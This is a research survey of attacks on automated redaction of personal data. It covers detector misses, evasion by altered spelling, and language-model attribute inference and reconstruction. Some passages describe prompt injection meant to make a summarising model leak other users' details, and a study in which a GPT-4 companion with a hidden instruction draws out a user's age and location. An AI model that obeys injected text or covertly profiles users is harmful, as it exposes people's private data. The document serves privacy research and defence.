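# Attacks on Automated Redaction and Pseudonymisation of Personal Data, and How the Tools Are Tested

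## What redaction and pseudonymisation do, and who attacks them

Redaction software, or a redactor, finds personal details in a text and removes or replaces them. Hospitals, courts and companies use redactors before they publish records or send documents to a language model hosted by another company. Some also build them into systems that summarise large numbers of private conversations. A redactor has a detector, which decides which stretches of text are personal details, and a replacement step, which decides what readers see instead. The central question is whether someone can still find out who a text is about after the names are removed. Sometimes they can, depending on what else the text contains, what the reader already knows, and whether the reader can do more than read.

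### One passage, four ways to hide it

Take a line from a clinic's notes, with a fictional patient and a fictional town:

> Nora Tillbrook (555-0142) is a bell-founder in Dunmarrow. She burned her left hand in the foundry fire of 3 March 2024.

A typical redactor would detect the name, the phone number, the town and the date. The operator then chooses what to replace them with.

| Form | Result |
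|---|---|
| Deletion | is a bell-founder in . She burned her left hand in the foundry fire of . |
| Masking | █████ (█████) is a bell-founder in █████. She burned her left hand in the foundry fire of █████. |
| Typed placeholders | [PERSON_1] ([PHONE_1]) is a bell-founder in [TOWN_1]. She burned her left hand in the foundry fire of [DATE_1]. |
| Surrogates | Alice Penhurst (555-0187) is a bell-founder in Pellbridge. She burned her left hand in the foundry fire of 19 June 2023. |

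Deleting personal details breaks the grammar of the text. Masking shows where each detail was but hides the rest. A placeholder, which is a numbered label in square brackets, also shows what kind of detail it replaced, and its number shows which mentions refer to the same person. This helps anyone who wants to use the text, including an attacker. A surrogate is a realistic false value. Surrogates read best, and if the detector misses a real name, a reader cannot easily tell it from the invented ones.

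Ochs and Habernal (2026), in *The Conundrum of Trustworthy Research on Attacking Personally Identifiable Information Removal Techniques*, sort the methods in much the same way, but use "redaction" only for deletion. They also ran a made-up message through Presidio, Microsoft's open-source redactor. In the masked version, each block of asterisks is exactly as long as the words it covers, and the last two letters of the email address stay visible. All four treatments leave the house number in place.

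Every row of the table still contains "bell-founder", "she" and "foundry fire" from Nora's line, because none of these is a name, number, place or date. Very few women cast bells for a living, and fewer still have been in a fire at work, so a search of local news might be enough to identify her.

### Details that identify in combination

A direct identifier points to one person by itself, such as a full name, a phone number or an email address. An indirect identifier, or quasi-identifier, is shared by many people but can single someone out in combination with other details, such as a job, a town or a date of birth. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, gives an example in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, published for consultation in July 2026. Several people on a street wear black suits and several are walking dogs,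 but only one person is doing both, so the two facts together single that person out on that street.

The best-known estimate of the problem's scale comes from the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) estimated from summary tables of the 1990 US census that 87% of Americans, or 216 million out of 248 million, had a combination of sex, five-digit ZIP code and full date of birth that nobody else shared. The share fell to 53% with the town in place of the ZIP code, and to 18% with the county.

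Cambridge, Massachusetts had 54,805 registered voters. The city's five ZIP codes, combined with two sexes, 365 birthdays and 100 birth years, make 365,000 possible combinations, nearly seven for every voter, so most voters shared theirs with no other voter. Sweeney had bought the city's voter list for twenty dollars. It gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex. Hospital records that states collected and passed on to researchers and industry often included those last three fields with the names removed, so anyone with both files could join them on those fields.

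The 87% is probably too high. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) redid the calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle had no definite explanation for the gap, since the earlier paper gave little detail about its method, but suspected the coarse age bands in the 1990 figures for ZIP codes. Golle's method can be checked. Suppose that *n* people in one ZIP code share a sex and a year of birth, and that birthdays fall evenly across the year. The expected share of them whose birthday is unique within the group is (364/365)^(n−1), which is about 76% for a group of 100 and 58% for a group of 200.

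The lower figure is therefore safer to quote, although the higher one still circulates, for example in *RAT-Bench*, a benchmark for redactors (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026). By either estimate, most Americans are unique on three facts that few people think of as secret. Golle's tables also show that far fewer people are unique when the birth date is less precise. With only the month and year of birth, 4.2% of people are unique within their ZIP code and sex, and with the year alone, 0.2% are.

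### Hiding in a group

Deliberately making facts vaguer is the usual way to reach k-anonymity, the condition that each person shares their recorded indirect identifiers with at least *k*−1 others. *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) formally requires every sequence of indirect-identifier values in a released table to occur there at least *k* times. Here are five patients of Nora's clinic, before and after the clinic makes their details vaguer.

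| Before | After | Complaint |
|---|---|---|
| bell-founder, Dunmarrow, born 1961 | metalworker, Dunmarrow, born 1960s | burn |
| blacksmith, Dunmarrow, born 1968 | metalworker, Dunmarrow, born 1960s | back pain |
| nurse, Kelsby, born 1982 | health worker, Kelsby, born 1980s | asthma |
| midwife, Kelsby, born 1984 | health worker, Kelsby, born 1980s | asthma |
| pharmacist, Kelsby, born 1987 | health worker, Kelsby, born 1980s | asthma |

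Before the change every row is unique, so *k* is 1. Afterwards the rows form a group of two and a group of three, so *k* is 2, the size of the smaller group. Someone who knows that a bell-founder from Dunmarrow visited the clinic now finds two matching rows and cannot tell whether she came about a burn or a bad back. The health workers are less protected, even though their group is larger, because all three have asthma. Anyone who knows that the midwife is in the table learns that she has asthma without working out which row is hers. The *k*-anonymity condition limits how surely an outsider can match a person to a row, but not what the outsider can learn about everyone in a group at once.

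A second weakness, which matters more for text, is that the clinic has to know which columns an outsider could match against other information. Sweeney states this assumption explicitly and concedes that a data holder who misjudges the columns will release data less anonymous than intended. The holder of a table can at least check its columns one at a time, but prose has no columns. The foundry fire is an indirect identifier for anyone who read about it in the newspaper, and a habit of phrasing is one for anyone who knows the writer's style. Nobody can list all such identifiers in advance.

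The idea is still useful for measuring re-identification risk in text, even where it fails as a method of anonymising it. Krčo and colleagues count a person as re-identified if the attacker recovers a direct identifier, or recovers indirect identifiers that together fit fewer than five people in the US population. Five is also the threshold in the UK's standard for health data.

### What "pseudonymised" and "anonymised" mean

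In the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, pseudonymisation means replacing identifying details so that the person can be identified only with additional information kept separately. The glossary entry *Pseudonymisation* from the EU's railway agency (ERA) reproduces the full definition, which also requires technical and organisational safeguards for that information. If Nora's clinic replaces her name with [PERSON_1] and keeps the key secured in another system, it has pseudonymised its notes. The notes are still personal data in the clinic's hands, so the law still applies to them.

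Calling data anonymised is a stronger claim, because it means that nobody can identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used. The EDPB adds that an insignificant chance of identification is acceptable, and that the same file can be anonymous for one holder and personal data for another. Regulators have their own tests for deciding when data is anonymous.

Researchers use these words more loosely. Ochs and Habernal use "pseudonymization" to mean substituting surrogates and discarding the link to the originals, and they note that this departs from the GDPR. Krčo and colleagues call the products they tested "text anonymization tools", although none removed the risk of re-identification. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a record can count as "de-identified" once its holder has removed eighteen listed types of detail, without any assessment of whether someone could still recognise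 the patient. In 2000, Sweeney was already complaining that people assumed data without names was anonymous. A dataset labelled "anonymised" may have gone through any of these procedures, so it is worth finding out which.

### Who attacks, and from where

An attacker need not be a criminal. The EDPB lists a person's partners, friends, colleagues and neighbours, alongside rogue employees, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies and companies that exploit legal loopholes. Many of them are allowed to read the file. Sweeney points out that access control limits who may receive information but not what a permitted recipient can infer from it. What an attacker can do also depends on where redaction happens.

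When an organisation publishes a dataset of court rulings or clinical notes, the attacker has the entire redacted text and unlimited time to work on it. They can search the web, buy a voter roll, talk to people who were there, or give the text to a language model and ask who fits the description. They usually cannot influence what went into the dataset. Nobody can recall the published copies if a better attack appears in a few years, and the EDPB expects the likelihood of re-identification to rise as techniques improve and more outside information becomes available. Caution also limits what gets published. German courts still redact their decisions by hand, and Ochs and Habernal report that only 2% of the rulings reach the public.

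A gateway is software between a user and a cloud model that replaces personal details in outgoing messages and restores them in the answers. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) describes the path a message takes. It starts in a "trusted local environment", which may be the user's own device or may include the servers of an employer or a bank. There the gateway replaces a name such as Nora Tillbrook with [PERSON_1] and keeps a list linking the two. Only the altered message goes to the cloud model. The model writes its answer about [PERSON_1], and the gateway restores the name before the user sees it.

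The possible attackers here are whoever runs the cloud model and whoever can access the connection. They see the altered message and the answer but not the list. However, they may see many messages from the same account, each with a few more facts that were left in, and the operator of the cloud model has a capable language model for piecing them together. An attacker can also tamper with the answer before the gateway handles it on the trusted side.

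Ganesh and colleagues doubt that word-by-word replacement can suit every use of such a model, because what is sensitive in one setting looks harmless in another. They found eleven publicly available tools for protecting prompts. Some replace details, and others run the model locally or in protected hardware. All eleven were for general chatbot use rather than a particular field such as medicine or law.

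Companies that run chatbots also want to know what people use them for, preferably without staff reading the conversations. Clio, a system from the AI company Anthropic that Krčo and colleagues list among the language-model approaches to redaction, uses a model to summarise each conversation and leave out personal details. Analysts see descriptions of groups of similar conversations. Someone who reads only those descriptions can learn little about any one user, since Nora's question about her hand would be covered by a line about treating minor burns. But anyone with an account, including an attacker, can write a conversation and so choose some of the text the model summarises. An attacker can't do this with a published dataset, because its text is already fixed.

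### Routes of attack

The easiest attack is to read a detail that the detector missed, like the house number in Presidio's output. Recall is the share of the personal details in a text that a detector finds. A detector with 99% recall still leaves ten thousand details exposed in a collection that contains a million.

Even if the detector caught everything on its list, an attacker can try to guess the missing details from the remaining words. Language models are good at this, and also at attribute inference, which means working out a fact that the text does not state, such as the writer's age, or their region from a dialect word or a local dish. Linkage instead matches the redacted text with another source that names the person. For Nora, that would be a newspaper report of the fire. Sweeney linked hospital tables to a voter roll in the same way.

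Ochs and Habernal think that researchers have overestimated how well guessing and linkage work on redacted text. In several of the experiments they examined, the attacking model had very probably been trained on the original documents, or the press had already printed the names. Recovering a film star's name from a redacted biography is weak evidence that a model could identify a private person who has no biography online. This is a strong objection to the published success rates, but it doesn't show that redaction is safe, and Ochs and Habernal don't claim that it does. They think only private texts could settle the matter, and that public researchers can rarely get or share such texts.

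The remaining routes require the attacker to do more than read. An attacker can target the step where a gateway restores real names, because it puts them back into text that an outsider has influenced. Against a system that summarises conversations, the attacker can try prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its operator. For example, an attacker might plant a conversation to make the model copy out details from other people's conversations that it should have dropped. Adversarial querying includes both this tactic and the milder one of questioning a language model about a redactor's output. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any output, is the main defence that does not depend on predicting what the attacker will write.

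## How tools detect personal data and what they miss

The personal data a detector misses depends on how it searches. Presidio is a good redactor to examine because its steps are separate and many comparisons use it as the baseline.

### Presidio step by step

The documentation for Microsoft's Presidio Analyzer describes a set of recognisers that each search the text for one or more kinds of personal detail. Details with a fixed format are easy to detect. A pattern recogniser finds them with a regular expression, or regex, a formula for the shape of a string. A US Social Security number, for example, is three digits, two digits and four digits joined by hyphens. Some patterns allow a further check. The last digit of a payment card number follows from the others by a fixed rule, so software can reject most random strings of the right length. A deny list is simpler still, since it is just a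 list of words to remove. Microsoft gives the example of titles such as "Mr." and "Dr."

Names and towns have no fixed format, so Presidio finds them with named-entity recognition, in which a model trained on labelled text marks words as people, places or organisations. The default model comes from spaCy, an open-source language library. It uses the word itself and the words around it, so it will probably mark "Tillbrook" after "Nora" as part of a person's name.

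Every detection has a type, a start and end position, and a confidence score. Nearby words can raise the score. Microsoft notes that a driver's licence number could be any nine-digit number, so nine digits are weak evidence unless a word like "licence" appears beside them. Presidio discards detections that score below a threshold that the operator can set. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026), a comparison of detectors, reports that Presidio's spaCy recogniser gives every detection the same score, 0.85, so lowering the threshold recovers uncertain numbers but no additional names.

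The software replaces the detected data last, after choosing between any overlapping detections from different recognisers. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline around Presidio for text on its way to a language model. The pipeline works from left to right, skips any detection that overlaps one it has already accepted, and then gives each distinct value its own numbered placeholder.

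### Language models as detectors

A developer can also fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on labelled examples, to detect only personal details. One such model, OpenAI's Privacy Filter, is small enough to run on a laptop. It reads the text once and assigns each word, or piece of a word, to one of eight categories or to none (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026, *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*). Changing the categories requires training it again.

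A prompted model needs no special training. The operator describes what to remove, and the model returns either a list of details or a redacted copy of the text. It can use much more context than a regex, but it is slower and can make errors that a regex cannot. Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested a small prompted model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 560 messy messages, and for 14 of them its output was too malformed for their software to read. Garza, Kotal and colleagues (2025), in *PRvL*, describe a model that added a name placeholder to a sentence with no name in it. A prompted model also receives the text alongside its instructions, which exposes it to prompt injection.

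### Recall, precision and over-redaction

Suppose a detector finds the name, phone number and date in Nora's line but misses the town, and hides "foundry" because it mistakes the word for a company name. Its recall is 3/4 because it found three of the four personal details. Its precision, the share of its detections that are correct, is also 3/4. Hiding "foundry" is over-redaction, which removes useful information without protecting anyone. Both measures matter because a tool that hid every word would have perfect recall but low precision.

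Yashwant and colleagues tested four redactor designs on 100 synthetic resumes, each with nine personal details to remove and six terms, such as skills and employers, to keep. Regexes combined with a search for the applicant's name found 800 of the 900 details, or 88.9%. They missed the name of the applicant's reference in every resume, because a name like "Greta Fontaine" fits no pattern. Presidio found all 900 details, as did two hybrids that used a model only for names and regexes for everything else. All four designs kept all 600 terms, but the three with a model needed a list of exceptions because spaCy tended to label the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person. The fastest hybrid took about 13 milliseconds per resume and Presidio about 38, a small difference compared with the nine-second language model call that follows.

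The perfect scores come from an easy test. The software already had each applicant's name and searched for it directly, so the model only had to find the references. The generator drew all 100 references from a list of five names. Yashwant and colleagues expect every design to miss some details in real text.

*PRvL* shows how much a change of text affects detection. Garza and colleagues compared an older type of entity recogniser (BERT-NER) with language models they had fine-tuned, trained to follow redaction instructions, or prompted with similar examples retrieved from a collection. They tested these systems on 1,000 synthetic texts from the same family as the training data, then on a separate English dataset. The table gives recall and precision in percent. A detail counts as found even if the tool gave it the wrong label.

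| Detector | Familiar text: recall | Familiar text: precision | New dataset: recall | New dataset: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-NER | 98.2 | 90.7 | 73.7 | 66.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 96.2 | 97.5 | 70.0 | 82.6 |
| DeepSeek-Q1, fine-tuned | 97.8 | 96.3 | 68.7 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 with retrieved examples | 90.0 | 88.6 | 77.6 | 91.4 |

The detectors' ranking by recall nearly reverses on the new dataset. GPT-4, which had no training on this task, was the worst of the four on familiar text and the best on the new dataset. Garza and colleagues conclude that language models generalise well. Their results on Spanish and Italian texts support this, since the language models kept high precision while BERT-NER's fell to 41% and 30%, which means it hid large amounts of harmless text. On the new English dataset, though, even the best detector missed more than one detail in five.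 Newer models would probably do better than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, but a score on familiar text is a poor guide to any detector's performance elsewhere.

### What slips through

Much of the personal data that detectors miss is in ordinary, carelessly typed text. Zafar and Nowaczyk wrote templates for seven kinds of messy message, including run-on sentences, abbreviations, typos and mixed English and Spanish, and filled them with invented details. Presidio still found every Social Security number, but it missed email addresses with "at" and "dot" spelled out and phone numbers with extensions. Typos impaired its detection more than any other kind of mess, while the small prompted model handled them much better.

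Unusual names were the biggest problem. Presidio's recall on towns fell from 72.5% in clean text to 45.7% in messy text. Many of the towns came from a random generator ("Kellieborough" is one), so no model could have seen them in training. This makes the test too harsh for tools that mostly process the names of large cities, but about right for a village such as Dunmarrow. Recall on personal names held up better, at 95.1%. The prompted model's recall on towns fell from 93.8% to 47.1%, but this partly overstates the leaks. The model often included the town in a longer street address, which the scoring counts as a miss even though the town would still be hidden. It also labelled many credit card numbers as Social Security numbers, which likewise counted as misses but would still be hidden. However, the scoring gave full credit for detections that covered only part of a detail, so some leaks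 went uncounted.

Detection also depends on the surrounding words. De Bourcy and colleagues tested Privacy Filter on the same kinds of personal detail with a clue before them ("my home number is..."), with a clue after them, and with no clue. It found 92% of the phone numbers when the clue came before, 57% when it came after and 32% when there was none. When a message defined a code word for an account number and gave the number later, recall fell as the distance between them grew.

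Recall also falls in other languages. According to the same model card, Privacy Filter found 96% of details in English sentences that contained a clue, but 79% in Hindi, 72% in Arabic and 71.5% in Turkish. The card also lists uncommon names, regional naming conventions and initials among the things the model may miss.

Initials are only one of the forms in which a text may refer to the same person. A clinic's notes might call a patient Nora Tillbrook, Mrs Tillbrook, Nora and N.T., and an attacker can identify her if redaction misses just one form that is specific enough. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages, with 51 categories of personal detail. Presidio found 23% of the details that appeared in full and 2% of those that appeared in part, such as an initial with a surname or the last four digits of an identity number. Anthropic's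 Claude Sonnet 4.6, working from a prompt, found 84% of the partial details. The benchmark is very difficult for Presidio, which found almost nothing in many of the 51 categories, however the text was worded.

One remedy is to search for personal data the organisation already holds. The pipeline that Yashwant and colleagues built takes the applicant's name from the company's records and searches for the full name and each part of it, regardless of capitalisation. It catches "Andre" as well as "Andre Kowalczyk", but gives the two forms different placeholders, so a reader of the output would think they were two people.

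### Altered spelling and normalisation

Someone who wants a detail to survive redaction can alter it in ways that a human reader barely notices, such as putting spaces between the digits of a number, inserting characters that take up no width on the screen, or swapping a Latin letter for a Cyrillic one that looks identical. A regex compares character codes, so a pattern written for the original string may not match the altered one. Language models can also miss altered details. Privacy Filter found 98% of the personal data in a standard benchmark (counted by word piece), but its recall was 63% on examples with odd spacing and 67% on numbers written out as words.

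The usual countermeasure is normalisation, which converts the text to a standard form before the detector searches it. The software replaces look-alike characters with their ordinary equivalents, deletes invisible ones and ignores gaps between digits. It also has to record where each character came from so that it can redact the right part of the original.

In *PerceptFence*, Negi and Beshane (2026) compared Presidio with a redactor they had designed for assistants that watch a shared screen, using 2,400 generated cases. Their redactor neutralised 83% of personal numbers with split digits, against 18% for Presidio. For passwords and keys disguised with look-alike characters, the figures were 65% and 21%. The gap was smaller for invisible characters, at 53% against 39%.

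Normalisation undoes only the tricks its designer thought of. The redactor had no decoder for Base64, a common way of writing data as plain letters and digits, and caught none of the details encoded that way, while Presidio caught 18%. Negi and Beshane wrote both the redactor and the test cases, which probably favours their tool, although they report the categories where it did worse.

Broader matching also removes things that readers need. In a second test, on images of developers' screens, the improved redactor kept only 76% of the harmless words relevant to the task when the type of screen had not been used in development. It mistook a login name followed by a server's address for an email address and removed the server's address every time, although an engineer might have been asking about that server. Converting Cyrillic letters to Latin ones carries a similar risk because it would garble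 ordinary Russian.

Reports on cyberattacks often put brackets around the dots and the "at" sign in an address so that nobody clicks on it by accident. In *CTIGuardian*, Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on such reports and then got it to repeat 12% to 14% of the IP and email addresses in them. They added regexes to Presidio for the common bracketed forms, but each new variant would need another, and Presidio still missed addresses written with round or curly brackets or broken into pieces.

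CTIGuardian first blocks questions that seem to be trying to get private details. A second model, GPT-4o mini, then redacts the answers, guided by a few examples. It handled variants that were not in its examples. No IP or email addresses from the training reports remained in the final output, but about 5% to 7% of software version numbers did. The count covers only exact matches, so a slightly altered address would not be counted as a leak.

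### Details that belong to no category

The words "bell-founder" and "foundry fire" remain in Nora's line after every treatment. They fit none of Privacy Filter's eight categories, and according to the model card, the model often preserves context that is not strongly linked to a person. An operator could add a category for occupations, but the redactor would then remove jobs from every text, even where they identify nobody.

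Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *REDACTIONBENCH*, built a benchmark around this difficulty. They annotated 200 documents from eleven fields by hand, about half of them based on real documents. They sorted the sensitive details into mandatory ones, which should never be visible, and contextual ones, whose sensitivity depends on who will read the document and why.

The R-Score metric divides the number of mandatory details a tool covers, with partial credit for partial coverage, by the total number of mandatory details plus penalties. A tool is penalised for hiding harmless text and for covering contextual details untidily. If a document has four mandatory details, and a tool covers three and a half of them and also hides one harmless phrase, the score is 3.5/(4+1), or 0.70. There is no penalty for leaving a contextual detail visible or for hiding it cleanly.

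Among the 35 models tested, the best small detectors, including Privacy Filter, scored 0.58. Large general-purpose models scored up to 0.71 when they used file-editing tools, and did worse when simply asked to redact. Brynjólfsson and colleagues also asked 85 ordinary people to redact parts of 48 of the documents. On those documents, the large models scored 0.81, slightly better than the 0.77 scored by the participants' most common choices. The participants lost points mainly by hiding too much.

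Participants agreed on the clear cases, hiding 89.4% of the mandatory details and leaving 94.1% of the harmless text alone. They hid only 47.7% of the contextual details. Some hid nearly all of these and others hardly any, which suggests that they had different ideas of privacy, not that they were careless. No detector can therefore have high recall on contextual details by everyone's standard. The benchmark doesn't test whether the details left visible would together identify someone, which RAT-Bench does measure.

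### How misses add up

Recall measures the share of mentions a detector finds, but one missed revealing mention is enough to expose a person. If a detector finds each mention with probability *r*, and its misses are independent, then it misses at least one of a document's *n* mentions with probability 1 − *r*^*n*. For a document with 20 mentions, 95% recall gives a leak probability of 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. At 99% recall, the probability is still about 18%. Reducing it to 5% would require recall of about 99.7%.

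Real misses are not independent, because they have common causes. A detector that doesn't recognise a rare surname in one sentence will often miss it in the next, and it may miss personal data throughout a document in a language it handles badly. At 95% recall, a detector misses 1,000 mentions in a set of 1,000 documents with 20 mentions each. Those misses could all fall in 50 documents, which would leak every mention, or they could be spread one per document, so that all 1,000 documents leak. The formula's 64% lies between these extremes, and recall alone is not enough to work out the true share.

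In the resume test, regexes leaked exactly one name from every resume, the worst possible leak rate, because every resume named a reference. With nine details per resume and recall of 88.9%, the formula predicts leaks from only 65% of the resumes. Misses can also be concentrated unfairly on particular people. A patient with a rare name may be exposed in every record that mentions her, while average recall looks good because the detector finds the common names.

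Running several detectors together, as Zafar and Nowaczyk recommend, also helps less when the detectors miss mentions for the same reasons. Two detectors with 95% recall and independent misses would together find 99.75% of mentions, which would reduce the 64% to about 5%. But running spaCy's model alongside Presidio's default setup would add nothing for names and towns, because Presidio already uses spaCy to find them.

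## Guessing removed details from the text that remains

Suppose a detector finds everything on its list, so that Nora's line reads "[PERSON_1] ([PHONE_1]) is a bell-founder in [TOWN_1]. She burned her left hand in the foundry fire of [DATE_1]." An attacker can still use a language model on the remaining words to guess facts such as Nora's age, town or income (attribute inference) or to try to restore the removed text (reconstruction). The two overlap, since Nora's town is both a fact about her and a gap in the text, but researchers score them differently. An attribute guess counts if it is right about the person, while a reconstruction usually counts only if it matches the removed words exactly.

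An attacker trying attribute inference on this line would ask a model for a few ranked guesses per attribute. "She" reveals the patient's sex, and her stated job suggests an income. Her age is harder to guess, though she is clearly an adult because she has a trade. The town is easier, because few places have a working bell foundry, and a model with information on their locations could rank them by likelihood.

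Reconstruction is harder. The model may guess the town in the same way, but the line contains no clue to the date, 3 March 2024, and the model can only suggest common names. An attacker who also has a collection of local newspapers may be able to recover both. A search for text resembling the line might find a report on a fire at the Dunmarrow foundry, which gives the town and the date. Searching again with those details might find an article that names the injured worker. Each correct guess makes the next one easier, but an early mistake can lead the search to the wrong town.

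### Attribute inference from online posts

Staab, Vero and colleagues drew attention to attribute inference with *Beyond Memorization* (2023). They took 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments in total, and labelled them by hand for eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They then gave each profile's comments to nine language models and asked for three ranked guesses per attribute. GPT-4, the most accurate model, was right on its first guess for 85.5% of the labels, and one of its three guesses was right for 95.2%. It did best on sex (98%) and place of birth (93%), and worst on income (63%). Staab and colleagues estimated that using the model cost a hundredth as much as using human labellers.

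The clues were often small. In one example, a writer complained of getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 guessed Melbourne because drivers there are known for that manoeuvre. Another writer remembered watching the 1969 moon landing in first grade, which puts their year of birth at about 1963.

GPT-4's 85.5% accuracy covers only the labels that Staab and colleagues were at least "quite certain" of after reading the profile. That left 1,066 labels out of a possible 4,160 (520 people times eight attributes), or about a quarter. The figure therefore means that GPT-4 nearly matched careful human readers on facts they could work out, not that it could profile 85% of Reddit users. The experiment can't show how often GPT-4 would be right about the other three quarters, and the labels are themselves well-informed guesses.

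Staab and colleagues then ran the comments through a commercial detector from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and replaced every place, person, organisation, date, age and number it found with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from place names the detector missed, but the pattern across difficulty levels suggests that much of it does not. Among the labels that people had found easiest, usually because the text stated the fact outright, accuracy fell from 85% to 44%. At the middle level, where readers had to infer the answer, it fell only from 78% to 64%. It fell least at the hardest level, from 69% to 62%, but that level had just 13 labels, so the drop amounts to one answer.

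An attacker who controls a chatbot can use it to draw out clues. Staab and colleagues simulated this with two copies of GPT-4. One played a user who had been told not to reveal personal details, and the other played a friendly companion with a hidden instruction to find out the user's age, sex and where the user lived. Over 224 conversations, the companion's first guesses were right 59% of the time.

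### Filling the gaps

For reconstruction, the most informative experiments vary what the attacker knows. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, built an attack in three steps:

1. A keyword-style search picks the 100 documents in a background collection that most resemble the redacted text.
2. For each gap, a second search model splits those documents into passages of about 600 characters and finds the ones most likely to contain the missing words. Charpentier and Lison trained it on Wikipedia biographies with the names masked, because ordinary search models rely heavily on names.
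3. A language model reads the best passages together with the words around the gap and writes in its guess. The filled gap then becomes part of the text, and the attack moves on to another.

They tested it on 298 Wikipedia biographies, 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and 298 clinical notes about invented patients. The table gives the percentage of gaps that a small model, fine-tuned for the task, filled with exactly the right words.

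| Text | No documents | General documents | Every original except this one | Every original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia biographies | 6 | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| Court judgments | 1 | 11 | 14 | 66 |
| Clinical notes | 18 | 19 | 42 | 91 |

The abstract's claim that the attack can recover "as many as 80%" of removed details comes from the last column, where the attacker's collection already contains the unredacted document. Some attackers are in that position, such as a hospital that receives a redacted copy of records it also holds, but they have little left to learn. The second column is closer to an outsider's position, though it still gives the attacker too much help with the court judgments, because the collection included three articles that a language model had written about each case.

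Names and other direct identifiers were much harder to recover than dates and places. In the judgments, the small model filled in none of them without documents and under 1% with general documents. With general documents, it got 12% of the indirect identifiers exactly right. A larger model, Mistral's 12-billion-parameter Nemo, scored 48% on a looser measure that gives credit for partly correct wording. These results for the judgments don't support Charpentier and Lison's conclusion that an attacker with modest background knowledge can recover most indirect identifiers.

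Another test measured whether the filled-in text helps to identify the person. A separate model ranked the 127 people in the judgments by how well they fitted each text. With every gap still masked, the right person was among its top ten for 28% of the judgments, against about 8% by chance. After the small model had filled the gaps using general documents, the figure rose only to 31.5%, so most of the improvement over chance came from the original wording around the gaps.

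In October the same pair, Charpentier and Lison (2025), tried to strengthen the attack in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*. They tested whether the order in which a model fills the gaps matters, since each guess affects the later ones. They filled the gaps from top to bottom, from bottom to top, at random, and from the model's most confident guess to its least confident. The order alone made little difference, but combining the answers from several orders helped more. The method adds up each answer's probabilities across the runs and picks the answer with the largest total. If two runs fill [TOWN_1] with Dunmarrow, at probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, and a third fills it with Kelsby at 0.6, the method picks Dunmarrow, by 0.7 to 0.6.

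On the court judgments with general documents, voting raised the share of exact matches from 10.5% for a single top-to-bottom pass to 14.5%. A version of the same model trained to reason step by step before answering reached 15.3% with voting, but took about 25 times as long. An attacker without the originals therefore still failed on about 85% of the gaps. When the collection included the originals, the same three figures were 45%, 49% and 57%, so reasoning helped more when the answer was in the collection. All these results come from one small model with four billion parameters, run once per setting. A frontier model would probably do better.

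### What the 74% figure counts

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, measured how much someone who already knows a few facts about a person can learn from a redacted collection. They report that Azure's redaction tool "fails to protect 74% of information" in a medical dataset called MedQA. This does not mean that 74% of patients were identified.

Their test first breaks each original record into single claims, such as "she drinks one glass of wine daily". The simulated attacker gets three of these claims, chosen at random and reworded, and uses them to search the redacted records for the best match. A language model then compares the matched record with the original and scores each claim as fully present, partly present or absent. The final result is the average score over all claims and records. In Nora's case, a colleague who knows about her job, her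 burn and her penicillin allergy would look for a redacted record that mentions all three and then read the rest of it.

So 74% is roughly the share of a record's content that such an attacker can still read. Without redaction, the same test gives 85% rather than 100%, because the search sometimes picks the wrong record and the scoring is imperfect. Azure's tool therefore lowered the figure by only 11 points. The small drop partly reflects the test data. The MedQA records are questions from the US medical licensing exam, which describe invented patients by age, symptoms and habits and contain few names or addresses. A tool designed to remove identifiers and keep medical details should leave most of such a text intact.

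The matching step is more worrying because, given the three facts, the search still found the right record 79% of the time after redaction, compared with 92% before. On a second dataset, of real conversations with ChatGPT, the rate fell from 97% to 82%. The attacker in these tests started with three facts taken from the record itself, and an acquaintance might know fewer facts, or ones the record leaves out. Having one model rewrite a text until another can no longer infer the author's attributes worked better on the medical records, with 54% of matches correct and about 47% of the content exposed.

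### Memory, fame and public reports

The objection from Ochs and Habernal, that such successes often come from memorised or already public data, applies to some attacks more than others.

In the clearest case, *Man vs the machine* (Patsakis and Lykousas, 2023) tested an attack on 1,080 short texts that volunteers had written about 20 famous people in the UK. A redactor called Textwash had removed the names, dates, places and other identifying details. Ochs and Habernal give the attack's success rate as 59%, or 50% when misleading surrogates replaced the real details. In the main test reported in the study's March 2023 version, GPT-3.5 named the right celebrity for 784 of the 1,080 texts, or 73%. Human readers had identified 26%. That version also reports a figure of 58.5%, which is the share of those 784 texts that GPT-3.5 could still identify after a second round of redaction, in which the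 model chose the words to remove.

The volunteers wrote their descriptions from scratch, so the model can't have memorised them, but its training data certainly included a great deal about the people described. *Textwash* (2022), the paper that introduced the redactor, had already concluded that human readers recognised famous people by combining tiny details with public knowledge. Ochs and Habernal add that a person's fame raises the attack's score. They show a redacted description of an actress, known for a film franchise and outspoken feminism, that fits two stars equally well. The model names the one who is probably more prominent in its training data. Had the text been about the other star, the attack would have failed and the redactor would have looked safer, although its output would have been the same. The experiment still shows that redaction can't hide celebrities from a model that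 knows them.

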